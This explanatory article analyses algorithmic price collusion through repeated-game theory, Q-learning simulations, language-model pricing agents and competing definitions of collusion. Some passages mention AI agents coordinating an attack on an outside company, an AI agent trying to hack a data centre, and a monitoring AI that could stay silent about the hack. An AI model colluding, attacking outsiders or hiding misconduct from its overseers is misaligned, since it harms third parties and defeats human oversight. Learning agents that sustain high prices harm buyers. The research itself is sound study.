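# When cooperation between AI agents becomes collusion against humans

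## Pricing games, repeated play and learning agents

Algorithmic collusion occurs when programs that set prices for competing sellers keep those prices above the competitive level. Its most debated form is autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which learning algorithms produce high prices though nobody designed or told them to. Many sellers already leave pricing to software. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the spread of learning algorithms, which keep adjusting prices as new market data come in. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

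Economists and competition lawyers regard collusion among sellers as a harm, while researchers in cooperative AI regard agents that can sustain cooperation as a success. Cooperative AI aims to make AI systems better at achieving joint gains with each other and with people. Both groups draw on much of the same theory of repeated games, in which a player benefits from restraint now because of how the other side will respond later.

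### The one-shot pricing game

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied a small simulated market that has since become the standard test bed, as Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, point out. Two sellers each offer a product of quality a = 2 that costs c = 1 to make. Each potential buyer takes one of the two products or goes without, an option (the "outside good") worth a₀ = 0. Demand follows the logit formula, which gives seller 1 this share of the potential buyers:

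q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and μ = 0.25 measures differentiation, or how different the products seem to buyers. If μ were close to zero, a seller with even a slightly lower price would take the whole market. A seller that charges a little more than its rival keeps some of its customers when μ is larger. Seller 1's profit is its margin times its share, (p₁ − c)q₁.

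Suppose the sellers meet once and set prices at the same moment. A slightly higher price earns more on each sale and loses some buyers, and the two effects balance where

p₁ = c + μ/(1 − q₁).

When both sellers satisfy this condition, neither gains by changing its own price. Economists call the result the Bertrand-Nash price, or the competitive price. In the example it is 1.473, and at that price each seller serves 47 percent of potential buyers and earns 0.223.

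A single owner of both products loses nothing when a buyer switches between them, only when a buyer stops buying altogether, so the pricing condition becomes p = c + μ/(1 − 2q). The solution, here 1.925, is the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit. Each product earns 0.337, about 50 percent more than under competition, and the share of potential buyers who buy neither product rises from 6 to 27 percent. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

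Both sellers would prefer a shared price of 1.92, but in a single encounter neither has a reason to keep to it. A seller whose rival charges 1.92 does best by charging 1.66. The seller then wins 62 percent of the buyers and earns a profit of 0.412, while the rival's profit drops to 0.201. The rival's best reply to 1.66 is lower still, and if the sellers keep replying this way, prices go from 1.92 to 1.66, 1.55, 1.51, 1.49 and on down towards 1.47. The table gives a seller's profit at the most important prices.

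| Own price | Profit if the rival charges 1.92 | Profit if the rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| 1.66 (best cut) | 0.412 | 0.195 |
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Without the middle row, this is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of the conflict between individual and joint interest. For the sellers, "cooperating" means charging the monopoly price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs, from highest to lowest: the temptation payoff for defecting alone (0.368 here), the reward for mutual cooperation (0.337), the punishment for mutual defection (0.223) and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0.118). In that order, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

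When sellers can choose any price, the game fits the prisoner's dilemma slightly less closely, because no single price is best against every rival price. A price of 1.66 earns more than 1.47 when the rival charges 1.92, but earns less when the rival charges 1.47. The game still has the dilemma's central feature, since its only equilibrium leaves both sellers worse off than an outcome they could have reached together.

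### Repeated play and the discount factor

Sellers usually compete repeatedly, so a seller that cuts its price today must consider what its rival will charge tomorrow. Economists compare present and future profits using a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where one euro of profit in the next period is worth δ euros now. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that δ = 1/(1 + R) if R is the interest rate per period. One can also read δ as the chance that the game continues for another round, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this hardly changes the mathematics.

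The sellers' restraint depends on not knowing which round is the last. If both knew that the market would close after round 100, each would cut its price in that round, because the other could not retaliate later. Neither would then gain by keeping its price high in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Now let each seller follow a simple plan: charge the monopoly price as long as everyone does, and if anyone ever cuts, charge the competitive price for good. Write π_M for the monopoly profit, π_D for the profit from the best one-period cut (D for deviation) and π_C for the competitive profit. A seller that sticks to the plan earns π_M in every period, worth π_M/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cuts earns π_D once and π_C ever after. Sticking to the plan is at least as good if

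π_M/(1 − δ) ≥ π_D + δπ_C/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (π_D − π_M)/(π_D − π_C).

In the example, this threshold is (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues likewise put it at about 40 percent. A seller that cuts its price gains 0.074 once and loses 0.115 in every later period, so only a very impatient seller would do it. At δ = 0.95, the value in their main simulations, staying at the monopoly price is worth 6.75 and cutting is worth 4.65.

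The threshold depends on the market. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of one half for two sellers of identical products, where a tiny price cut captures every customer and competition leaves no profit. With n such sellers it is 1 − 1/n, so a third seller raises it to about 0.67. As the number of sellers grows, each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and gains more by undercutting the rest.

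Still, 0.39 is a low threshold. It means that the threat of permanent punishment works at any interest rate below roughly 150 percent per period, and for software that reprices every day or every hour, the actual rate per period is close to zero. Impatience is therefore probably not the main obstacle to collusion. Coordination is the harder problem. A family of results called the folk theorem shows that patient players have a great many possible equilibria, including permanent competition, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in predicting which one a given industry will reach. This is one reason researchers turned to simulation.

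### Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and stick-and-carrot

The plan just described, called grim trigger, is a reward-punishment scheme, in which a seller keeps its price high while others do and responds to a price cut with a period of low prices. Ivaldi and colleagues set two requirements for any such scheme. The punishment must cost the cheater more than the price cut brought in, and the punishers must find it in their own interest to carry out the punishment when the time comes. Grim trigger easily meets the second requirement, because charging the competitive price is each seller's best reply when the others charge it. Its defect is that a single price cut, even a mistaken or experimental one, ends the high prices permanently.

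Tit-for-tat is more lenient. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. It became famous when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for two repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and tit-for-tat won both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Axelrod thought it won because it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives quickly and is easy for other players to understand. It has done worse in later tournaments, finishing fourteenth out of fifty in the closest replication of Axelrod's set-up.

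In the pricing example, with only the monopoly and competitive prices allowed, tit-for-tat deters cuts whenever δ is at least 0.21 (grim trigger has the same threshold in this two-price version). But it has trouble meeting the requirement that punishers should want to punish. Suppose that one of two tit-for-tat sellers slips and charges 1.47 for a single period. The other copies the cut as the first goes back to 1.92, and from then on they take turns cutting, each earning 0.368 and 0.118 in alternation. That averages about 0.24 per period, against 0.337 if the injured seller had ignored the slip. Game theorists say tit-for-tat is not "subgame perfect", because a patient seller would rather not carry out the threat after a rival's cut.

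A stick-and-carrot strategy fixes this by making the punishment short, harsh and compulsory for everyone. The economist Dilip Abreu worked it out for markets with few sellers in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986). *Application*, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture chapter on implicit cartels, describes how it works. The sellers begin in a "carrot" state with high profits. If any seller deviates, they all move to a "stick" state for one period. They return to the carrot state if everyone does what the stick state requires; otherwise, the stick period starts over.

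Let the stick be one period of selling at cost, a price of 1, with no profit for anybody. Two conditions must hold.

- In the carrot state, the gain from a cut (0.074) must not exceed the discounted loss of one period's monopoly profit (δ × 0.337). This holds from δ = 0.22.
- In the stick state, a seller could cheat on the punishment by charging about 1.32 and earning 0.069. That gain must also stay below δ × 0.337, because shirking delays the return to high prices by a period. This holds from about δ = 0.20.

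So a single period of pricing at cost deters a price cut when δ is at least 0.22, while grim trigger, which punishes forever, needs 0.39. The shorter punishment works at a lower δ because pricing at cost is harsher than ordinary competitive pricing. One period of competitive pricing, followed by a return to the monopoly price, would deter a cut only when δ is at least about 0.65. The lecture chapter also describes price wars that last several periods and start over whenever a seller deviates.

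All of these strategies are forms of reciprocity. Biologists who study how cooperation evolves call it "direct reciprocity" when individuals meet repeatedly and, as *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* puts it, condition their decisions on the other player's previous behaviour. A seller that keeps its price at 1.92 because its rival did so yesterday is reciprocating in this sense. Tit-for-tat responds to the rival's last move, grim trigger to the whole history, and stick-and-carrot to whether both sellers, including the punisher, did their part in the last period. Abreu (1988) gave the general recipe, which is to specify a path for the players to follow and a punishment for any departure from it or from an earlier punishment.

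### How a Q-learning agent sets prices

A learning algorithm has to work without the demand formula that a theorist would use to derive these strategies by hand. Much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation.

In Calvano and colleagues' version, an agent chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The situation, or "state", is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs, so the table has 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and then always choosing the price with the highest estimate.

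After each period the agent changes one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. The term in brackets is the profit π just earned plus the discounted value of the state s′ that the action led to. The value of s′ is the highest number in its row.

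To see it at work, take α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and some invented table entries. (They are of a realistic size, since earning the monopoly profit forever is worth 6.75 and the competitive profit forever 4.46.) Both sellers charged 1.92 last period. In that row the table holds 6.70 for staying at 1.92 and 6.75 for cutting to 1.66, so the agent cuts. It earns 0.412. The new state is "I charged 1.66, the rival charged 1.92", and the best entry in its row is only 6.00, because on earlier visits the rival answered with low prices. The bracket comes to 0.412 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.112, and the cell for the cut becomes

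0.85 × 6.75 + 0.15 × 6.112 = 6.65.

That is below 6.70. The next time both prices are at 1.92, the highest entry in the row is for keeping the price unchanged, even though the cut has just earned more than keeping it would have.

The rival's reaction enters the formula through the value of the next state. No term stands for the rival's strategy, or for anything like loyalty or revenge. Nisan and Zerah argue that the forward-looking next-state term is what makes collusion possible. Having last period's prices as the state is not sufficient, they argue, because an agent can react to past prices and still maximize only immediate profit. If δ is zero in the example, cutting the price always has the higher value, 0.412 against 0.337.

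An agent that always picked the price with the highest entry in its table would never learn whether prices that looked bad early on were actually good, or whether the rival had stopped responding to price cuts. Q-learning therefore includes exploration. With probability ε the agent draws one of the 15 prices at random, and otherwise it takes the price with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time as ε = e^(−βt), where t counts the periods. At β = 0.000004, the setting they examined most closely, the chance of a random price is still 67 percent after 100,000 periods and falls below 2 percent after a million.

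This is slow, but under certain conditions a single Q-learning agent in a stable environment will arrive at the best possible strategy. But when two such agents share a market, each is part of the other's environment, which keeps changing while both explore and learn. No general theorem guarantees that they will settle down, let alone at which prices.

### How a language model agent differs

A language model agent is a large language model that receives a goal and a market history in words and chooses actions repeatedly. Fish and colleagues placed such agents in the same logit market for runs of 300 periods. In each period the model reads a prompt that gives its goal (to maximise the user's profit in the long run), its cost, an upper limit meant to keep its prices in a sensible range, and up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits. The prompt also contains the "plans and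 insights" that the model wrote in the previous period, since it otherwise carries nothing over from one call to the next. The model then explains its reasoning, writes new plans and insights, and sets a price. Unlike a Q-learning agent, it has no table to fill in and no exploration rate. Its earlier training on huge amounts of text lets it price sensibly from the start, without the hundreds of thousands of practice rounds that Q-learning needs, and whatever it learns about this particular market is in the price history and its notes. The basic set-up also has no δ, and the agent's patience comes from the words "in the long run".

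## What separates collusion from cooperation

The reciprocal strategies that keep two sellers at the monopoly price work equally well for cooperation that nobody would object to. Suppose two farmers share a drainage ditch, and each decides every spring whether to help clear it. If helping has the same payoffs as charging the monopoly price, and staying home has the same payoffs as charging the competitive price, the farmers face the same prisoner's dilemma as the sellers. Tit-for-tat would then keep them both digging at the same discount factors that keep the sellers at the monopoly price.

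In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that Q-learners in self-play can learn to cooperate in this abstract game. Under broad conditions, the learners arrive not at permanent defection but at "Pavlov", the strategy of repeating the last move after a good result and switching after a bad one. The researchers call this behaviour cooperative and give collusive price-setting as an instance of it. They also describe permanent defection as "Pareto-dominated", meaning that another outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. That is true of the farmers, but it is true of the sellers only if one leaves out the buyers, who do best when both sellers defect.

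### What the buyers lose

The demand formula also gives the size of the buyers' loss. Consumer surplus is the amount by which buyers value what they buy above what they pay for it. For the logit demand in Calvano and colleagues' market, it comes to this much per potential buyer:

CS = μ × ln[ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

A small rise in p₁ lowers CS by q₁ times the rise, which is the extra amount seller 1's customers pay. If a₀ = 0, CS is zero when there is nothing to buy, because only the last term remains and ln(1) = 0.

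At the competitive price of 1.473, each product contributes 8.23 to the sum in brackets and the outside good contributes 1. The sum is 17.47, its logarithm is 2.860, and CS is a quarter of that, or 0.715. At the monopoly price of 1.925, each product contributes 1.35, the sum is 3.70, and CS is 0.327.

| Per potential buyer and period | Price 1.473 | Price 1.925 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of both sellers | 0.446 | 0.675 | +0.229 |
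| Buyers' surplus | 0.715 | 0.327 | −0.388 |
| Total | 1.161 | 1.002 | −0.159 |

Most of the buyers' loss goes to the sellers. The 73 percent of potential buyers who still buy each pay 0.452 more, which transfers 0.330 to the sellers. Another 21 percent stop buying, so they lose 0.058 and the sellers lose the 0.101 of margin they used to earn on those sales. These two losses make up the 0.159 that nobody receives. When the farmers switch from defecting to cooperating, they gain the same 0.229 as the sellers, but no one loses anything.

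### Definitions by outcome, strategy and origin

The simplest definition of collusion depends only on prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) applies the term to learning algorithms whose prices end up above the equilibrium of the one-shot game. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the same broad sense, though it acknowledges that the strict meaning is narrower. In support, it quotes the economist Ibrahim Abada and co-authors, who say that high prices harm consumers whatever pricing rule or learning process produces them. Buyers in the example lose 0.388 whether the sellers are deterring each other or have failed to notice that a price cut would raise their profits. An outside observer can apply the definition without seeing anyone's software, but needs to estimate costs and demand to work out the competitive price.

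The economist Harrington (2019) rejects this definition in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. If sellers lobbied the government for a price floor above the competitive level and got it, prices would be high because of regulation rather than collusion. Harrington instead defines collusion by the reward-punishment scheme that keeps prices high, and likens it to a contract that the parties must enforce themselves.

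Collusion in this sense does not depend on the law. Harrington mentions that representatives of Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples arranged to restrict competition in the sale of alum, more than four centuries before the US Sherman Act of 1890. To decide whether collusion is unlawful, courts usually look for an agreement.

Calvano and colleagues adopt Harrington's definition partly because it separates high prices that will last from those that won't. Firms would soon drop software that charged high prices because it grossly failed to optimise, but neither firm gains by replacing its program if a reward-punishment scheme supports the high price.

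The narrower definition excludes some high prices that last. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes "naive collusion", in which Q-learning sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without any punishment. The definition is also hard to apply. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites work on a familiar pattern in simulations, in which one seller cuts its price, the other follows, and both return to the old level. Strategies with no reward-punishment scheme can produce the same pattern. A full test would have to examine every deviation either seller could make, which is feasible when agents choose between two prices but not when they choose among 15.

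Harrington has since co-written a broader definition. In a 2024 survey of the field, he, Abada, Xavier Lambin and Janusz Meylahn define algorithmic collusion by its origin, as supracompetitive prices that learning algorithms produce without anyone having designed or told them to. This definition includes naive collusion as well as reward-punishment schemes, but it excludes the price floor. It also excludes some ordinary collusion, such as managers who agree on a price and use software to police it, or a vendor that builds a program to keep its clients' prices up.

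### A definition for agents in general

All of these definitions concern markets. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), proposed one for any game that unfolds over time and in which each agent may see only part of the situation. Let π and π′ be two ways for all the agents to play, and let U^k(π) be the discounted total that agent k can expect under π. Then π′ is "weakly collusive" relative to π if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, nobody is both, and

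U^j(π′) > U^j(π) for every colluder j,

U^i(π′) < U^i(π) for every victim i.

It is "strongly collusive" if both π and π′ are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its own play alone.

Collusion is commonly understood to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together and a joint benefit at somebody's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the last element. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) explains that they did so because victims suffer whether or not the colluders hide, and whether or not an artificial system can have intentions.

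To apply the definition to the pricing example, let π be permanent competitive pricing and π′ grim trigger at the monopoly price, with δ = 0.95. Each seller's total rises from 4.46 to 6.75, and the buyers' total falls from 14.30 to 6.54. Both π and π′ are equilibria, so the collusion is strong. Two sellers that each charged 1.92 whatever the other did would be colluding only weakly, because either could gain by cutting its price. Strong collusion in this market comes close to Harrington's definition, because the one-shot game has a single equilibrium and a seller has reason to hold its price above that level only if its rival's later prices depend on its own. Weak collusion comes close to the definition by outcome. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the definition to language models playing games, tests only for weak collusion, on the grounds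 that such agents need not play equilibria.

Rose and colleagues doubt that language models have consistent utilities, and they argue that a definition based on utilities indirectly reintroduces intention. They also object that the definition requires victims to be players in the game, when real victims often are not. Even the buyers in the pricing simulations are only a demand formula, and the calculation above had to treat them as players. In a 2026 incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack that harmed the AI company Hugging Face, which was outside the agents' task. For these reasons, Rose and colleagues say that a group colludes when its members communicate and then take actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, regards as harmful. Watching each other's past actions counts as communicating, so sellers that only observe prices could still qualify.

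A deeper problem is that the inequalities are symmetrical. If the price moves from the monopoly level to the competitive one, every potential buyer gains and both sellers lose, so the definition, taken literally, implies that the buyers have strongly colluded against the sellers. Using competition as the baseline rules out this reading, but the definition doesn't require that baseline.

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, also argues that the word "collusion" expresses only the speaker's disapproval. In its example, an AI agent tries to hack a data centre, and a second AI that monitors it alerts the staff, who shut the agent down. From the hacker's point of view, the monitor and the staff have colluded against it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, comes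 close to this view by defining AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

### Four possible marks

People who call something collusion usually have a more specific complaint. They may object that the parties acted in secret, that they harmed outsiders (people who are neither agents nor principals in the dealings), that an agent betrayed the principal it acts for, or that the parties undermined an institution that depends on their rivalry. Five cases help test these criteria.

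- Two driverless cars reach a junction together, and one lets the other go first.
- Two of the three bidders in an auction form a ring and agree that one of them will stay out. They value the item at 100 and 90 and the third bidder values it at 40, so the price falls from about 90 to about 40.
- One monopolist sells both products in the pricing example. The buyers' purchasing agents bargain as a group and bring the price down from 1.925 to 1.473.
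- A factory pays a haulier to dump waste on a neighbour's land.
- Two pricing algorithms with no memory of past prices settle at 1.92.

| Case | Secret? | Harm to outsiders? | Breach of duty to a principal? | Defeat of rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at a junction | No | No | No | No |
| Bidding ring | Usually | Yes, the seller | No | Yes |
| Buyers' pool | No | Yes, the monopolist | No | No |
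| Dumping | Usually | Yes, the neighbour | No | No |
| Algorithms without memory | No | Yes, the buyers | No | In effect only |

One reader of the LessWrong post objected that the dictionary definition of collusion includes secrecy. The definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) also requires agents to coordinate secretly, against the designer's rules and at others' expense. Yet it also covers tacit coordination that emerges from shared incentives, and sellers that coordinate by watching each other's posted prices are hiding nothing. A ring that announced itself at the start of the auction would still buy the item for 40 if the seller had no time to react. Secret coordination can also be harmless, as in the post's example of friends planning a surprise birthday party.

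Secrecy keeps the victim from responding. A seller who knew about the ring could refuse to accept less than 80. Concealment is therefore a useful warning sign, and the LessWrong post grants that a definition based on it has some appeal for safety research while people are still more powerful than AI systems and can stop what they see. But the post also points out that people readily described the agents in the OpenAI incident as colluding, although investigators found only rare signs that the agents were trying to evade human detection.

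Requiring harm to outsiders correctly clears the cars, and without such harm there would be little reason to object to the ring. But harm alone is far too broad a test. Dumping waste wrongs the neighbour, but most people would call it pollution or trespass. Ordinary competition also harms outsiders. Another reader of the post gives the example of a friend who helps improve a business plan, which disadvantages other businesses. Counting only harm that exceeds the colluders' gain does not help, because the ring gains the 50 that the seller loses and the item still goes to the bidder who values it most. In the buyers' pool, the buyers gain 0.388 and the monopolist loses 0.229, so total surplus rises by 0.159.

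No agent in the table has betrayed its principal, and the pricing algorithms serve their owners very well. Price collusion therefore does not require a breach of duty, though such breaches matter in other cases.

The remaining difference is that collusion removes rivalry that other people rely on. In the pricing example, the buyer is protected from a price of 1.92 only because each seller would rather charge 1.66 when the other does not retaliate. An auction likewise relies on competing bidders to push up the price. When sellers or bidders act together, the market or auction looks the same from outside but no longer does what others rely on it to do. The junction and the neighbour's property don't depend on competition, since the first relies on cars giving way and the second on people staying off it.

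The buyers' pool is harder to tell apart from the ring, since in both cases buyers agree to act as one towards a single seller. But an auction uses the bids to decide who gets the item and at what price, whereas the monopolist posts a price and has enough stock for everyone. The buyers were therefore never bidding against each other, and there is no competition between them for the pool to suppress. If stock ran short and the monopolist began selling to the highest bidders, the same pool would become a bidding ring.

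For the algorithms without memory, the answer depends on whether "defeat" refers to the result or to the conduct. Buyers pay 1.92 either way. But neither algorithm's price depends on what the other did before, so a seller that installed better software would gain by cutting to 1.66, and rivalry would resume. Against a patient rival playing grim trigger, a seller with better software would not gain from any cut. It seems more accurate to call the first situation a failure of competition and to keep "collusion" for the second, although someone concerned only with what buyers pay could reasonably use "collusion" for both. Simulations are needed to show which of the two situations learning algorithms produce.

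Collusion in markets is therefore identified by two features together, harm to outsiders and the defeat of rivalry. These features also answer part of the LessWrong post's challenge. Once we know how an institution works, whether joint conduct defeats it is a question of fact, not of disapproval. A monitor that reports a hacking attempt does what the security arrangement depends on, so it has not colluded with the staff. The post is more persuasive in its example of AI companies that agree to slow down training, which it compares to earlier technology firms agreeing to save on research. Both agreements suspend a rivalry, so approving of one and condemning the other requires a judgment about what each rivalry is good for, which cannot be derived from the structure of the game.

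### Outsiders and principals

Breach of duty is most relevant when the victim is someone the agents work for. If the monitor in the data centre had agreed to keep quiet about the hacking attempt, it would have betrayed the staff who relied on its reports. This kind of collusion can happen without a market or auction. Monitoring depends on the monitor and the agent acting separately, much as a market depends on sellers doing so. *Colosseum* (2026) studies collusion of this kind, in which some of the agents meant to pursue a common objective form a coalition with its own aims.

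AI agents can collude against outsiders or against their principals, the people they act for. Agents that collude against outsiders benefit their principals at the expense of third parties, as pricing algorithms do when they keep prices high. The owners profit and have little reason to look into how the software does it, so any check has to come from buyers, competitors or the state. When agents collude against their principals, the principals have good reason to stop it if they can find out.

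The same conduct can harm both the agents' owners and the buyers. Suppose two pricing agents were rewarded for the margin on each sale instead of total profit, and held each other to a price of 2.40. Each owner would earn 0.201 per period, less than under open competition, and the buyers' surplus would fall to 0.085.

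## How Q-learning agents learn to reward and punish

Calvano and colleagues studied what keeps prices high when learning algorithms compete. They let two Q-learning agents sell against each other until both stopped changing their strategies, and then intervened. Each agent had the 15 prices and one-period memory described earlier, a discount factor of 0.95, and no advance knowledge of demand or of its rival. Its table initially held the profits it would earn against a rival that set prices at random.

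What an agent learns could depend on the learning rate α and on β, the speed at which random exploration fades, so the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of 100 values of each. They treated a session as finished once both agents' best prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, after about 400,000 periods when exploration faded quickly and several million when it faded slowly.

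The researchers measured success by the profit gain, which places the average profit π̄ on a scale from competition (0) to monopoly (1):

Δ = (π̄ − π_C) / (π_M − π_C)

The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the whole grid of α and β. In the setting examined most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), it was 85 percent, so each seller earned about 0.320 per period in the units used earlier, compared with 0.223 under competition and 0.337 under monopoly.

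The agents reached these profits in different ways. In the closely studied setting, both settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In another 37 percent they settled on constant but different prices, and in the rest their prices cycled, mostly repeating every two periods.

To check whether either agent could have done better, the researchers held one agent's final strategy fixed, calculated the best possible reply to it, and compared that reply with what the other agent had learned. In about half of the sessions, both agents were playing a best reply along the path that prices actually took, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium. The share was 67 percent where prices were constant and 2.5 percent where they cycled over three or more periods. On average, an agent gave up only 0.2 percent of its discounted profit, often because the ideal price lay between two of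 the 15 it could choose. The profit gain was the same in the equilibrium sessions as in the others, so the agents' mistakes did not cause the high prices.

### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested what would happen to a seller that cut its price from a high equilibrium level. After the agents had finished learning, the researchers made one charge a lower price for a single period, then let both follow their own strategies again.

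When both agents settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78. The table shows the average results of price cuts from 1.78.

| Forced price | Rival's next price | Deviator's next price | Change in deviator's discounted profit | Share of cuts that did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.56 | −4% | 99% |
| 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.55 | −3% | 96% |
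| 1.66 | 1.54 | 1.58 | −3% | 98% |
| 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |

A price cut to 1.58 is close to the most profitable cut. The rival still charges 1.78 in the period of the cut because it reacts only to the previous period's prices, so the deviator's profit, calculated with the logit formula, rises from 0.322 to 0.353.

In the next period the rival drops its price by 13 percent, to about 1.54. The deviator is now free to choose again and could go back to 1.78, but it charges about 1.55, even though the last price it saw from its rival was still high. The researchers point out that it would have no reason to do this unless its table already reflected the rival's coming price cut. With both prices this low, the deviator earns 0.252, so the first period of punishment costs it 0.070, more than twice the 0.031 it gained.

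After that, the two prices rise together, in most cases returning to their old level within five to seven periods. Each period of the recovery adds a little to the deviator's loss. Across all sessions, cutting to the price that maximized one-period profit was unprofitable overall in more than 95 percent of cases.

The smallest price cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, is the most informative. Both prices then fall much further, to about 1.55, before they recover. This is much easier to explain as punishment than as a mechanical drift back to the usual prices, which would have produced a small rise after the cut. Across the grid of α and β, settings with harsher punishments also had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

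### Why the punishments end

Grim trigger, the strategy that theorists use most often, never appeared in these sessions. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Suppose two agents learned a one-period version of grim trigger, charging the monopoly price only if both had just charged it. While each agent still picked a random price 10 percent of the time, there would be about an 18 percent chance, whenever both had just charged the monopoly price, that at least one would leave it in the next period. To return, both would have to pick the monopoly price at random in the same period, which happens about once in 22,500 periods. The pair would spend almost all its time at low prices and have little chance to learn that the high price is more profitable, so this kind of training can only produce strategies that recover from random deviations.

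In 92 percent of sessions, the learned strategies returned prices to their usual level from every one of the 225 possible states. In one session that the researchers mapped in full, the return took six steps on average and 18 at most. From most starting points, prices first fell to a low level, roughly equal for both sellers, and then rose. This happened even when both sellers had left the usual price at the same time.

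The pattern is closest to a stick-and-carrot strategy, because the punishment is temporary and the seller that cut its price takes part in it. But the punishment is milder than it could be, since 1.54 is still above the competitive price of 1.47. High prices also return gradually, whereas Abreu's strategies restore them in a single step.

Tit-for-tat describes the agents' behavior less well. A tit-for-tat seller would answer a price of 1.43 with 1.43 and a price of 1.74 with 1.74, while these agents charge about 1.54 in both cases. Two tit-for-tat sellers would also take turns undercutting each other after one of them cut its price, whereas the Q-learning agents lower and then raise their prices together.

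However, the learned strategies almost never formed a subgame perfect equilibrium, which would require a best reply in all 225 states, including those the agents hardly ever visited once they had settled. The average loss from not playing a best reply was just under 2 percent across all states.

### When collusion gets harder

If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when punishment cannot work. Calvano and colleagues tested this by lowering the discount factor δ, which makes the agents less patient. The profit gain fell steadily as δ fell, reaching 16 percent at a δ of 0.35, just below the value of about 0.39 required for grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price. The 16 percent figure overstates the collusion, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 on offer, and two agents that chose the next price above it would show a gain of 12 percent. At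 still lower values of δ the gain rose slightly again, which did not fit the theory. The researchers suspect that δ also changes how fast the agents learn.

Agents with no memory of past prices cannot punish, and their profit gain was only slightly higher than the 12 percent that the price grid can produce. These two tests are good evidence that the agents can learn to compete when competition is the only equilibrium.

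The researchers then changed the market, one feature at a time.

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, moderately | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, more strongly | 70% |
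| 100 prices to choose from | 70% |
| A further seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

More sellers reduce the gain, as theory predicts, but part of the drop comes from the learning method. A table for three sellers has about 50,000 cells and one for four has more than 750,000, so the same amount of exploration covers each cell far less often. When three sellers explored more, the gain rose to almost 75 percent.

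Economists usually expect unequal costs to make tacit collusion difficult, because the sellers must settle how to share the profit as well as how high to price. The agents colluded anyway. Their joint profit would have been highest if the low-cost seller had sold more and the high-cost seller less. Instead, they settled on prices that gave the high-cost seller the larger proportional increase in profit, which reduced the total.

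Random entry was the most disruptive. Fewer than 10 percent of those sessions ended in equilibrium, the punishments were mild, and many price cuts were profitable.

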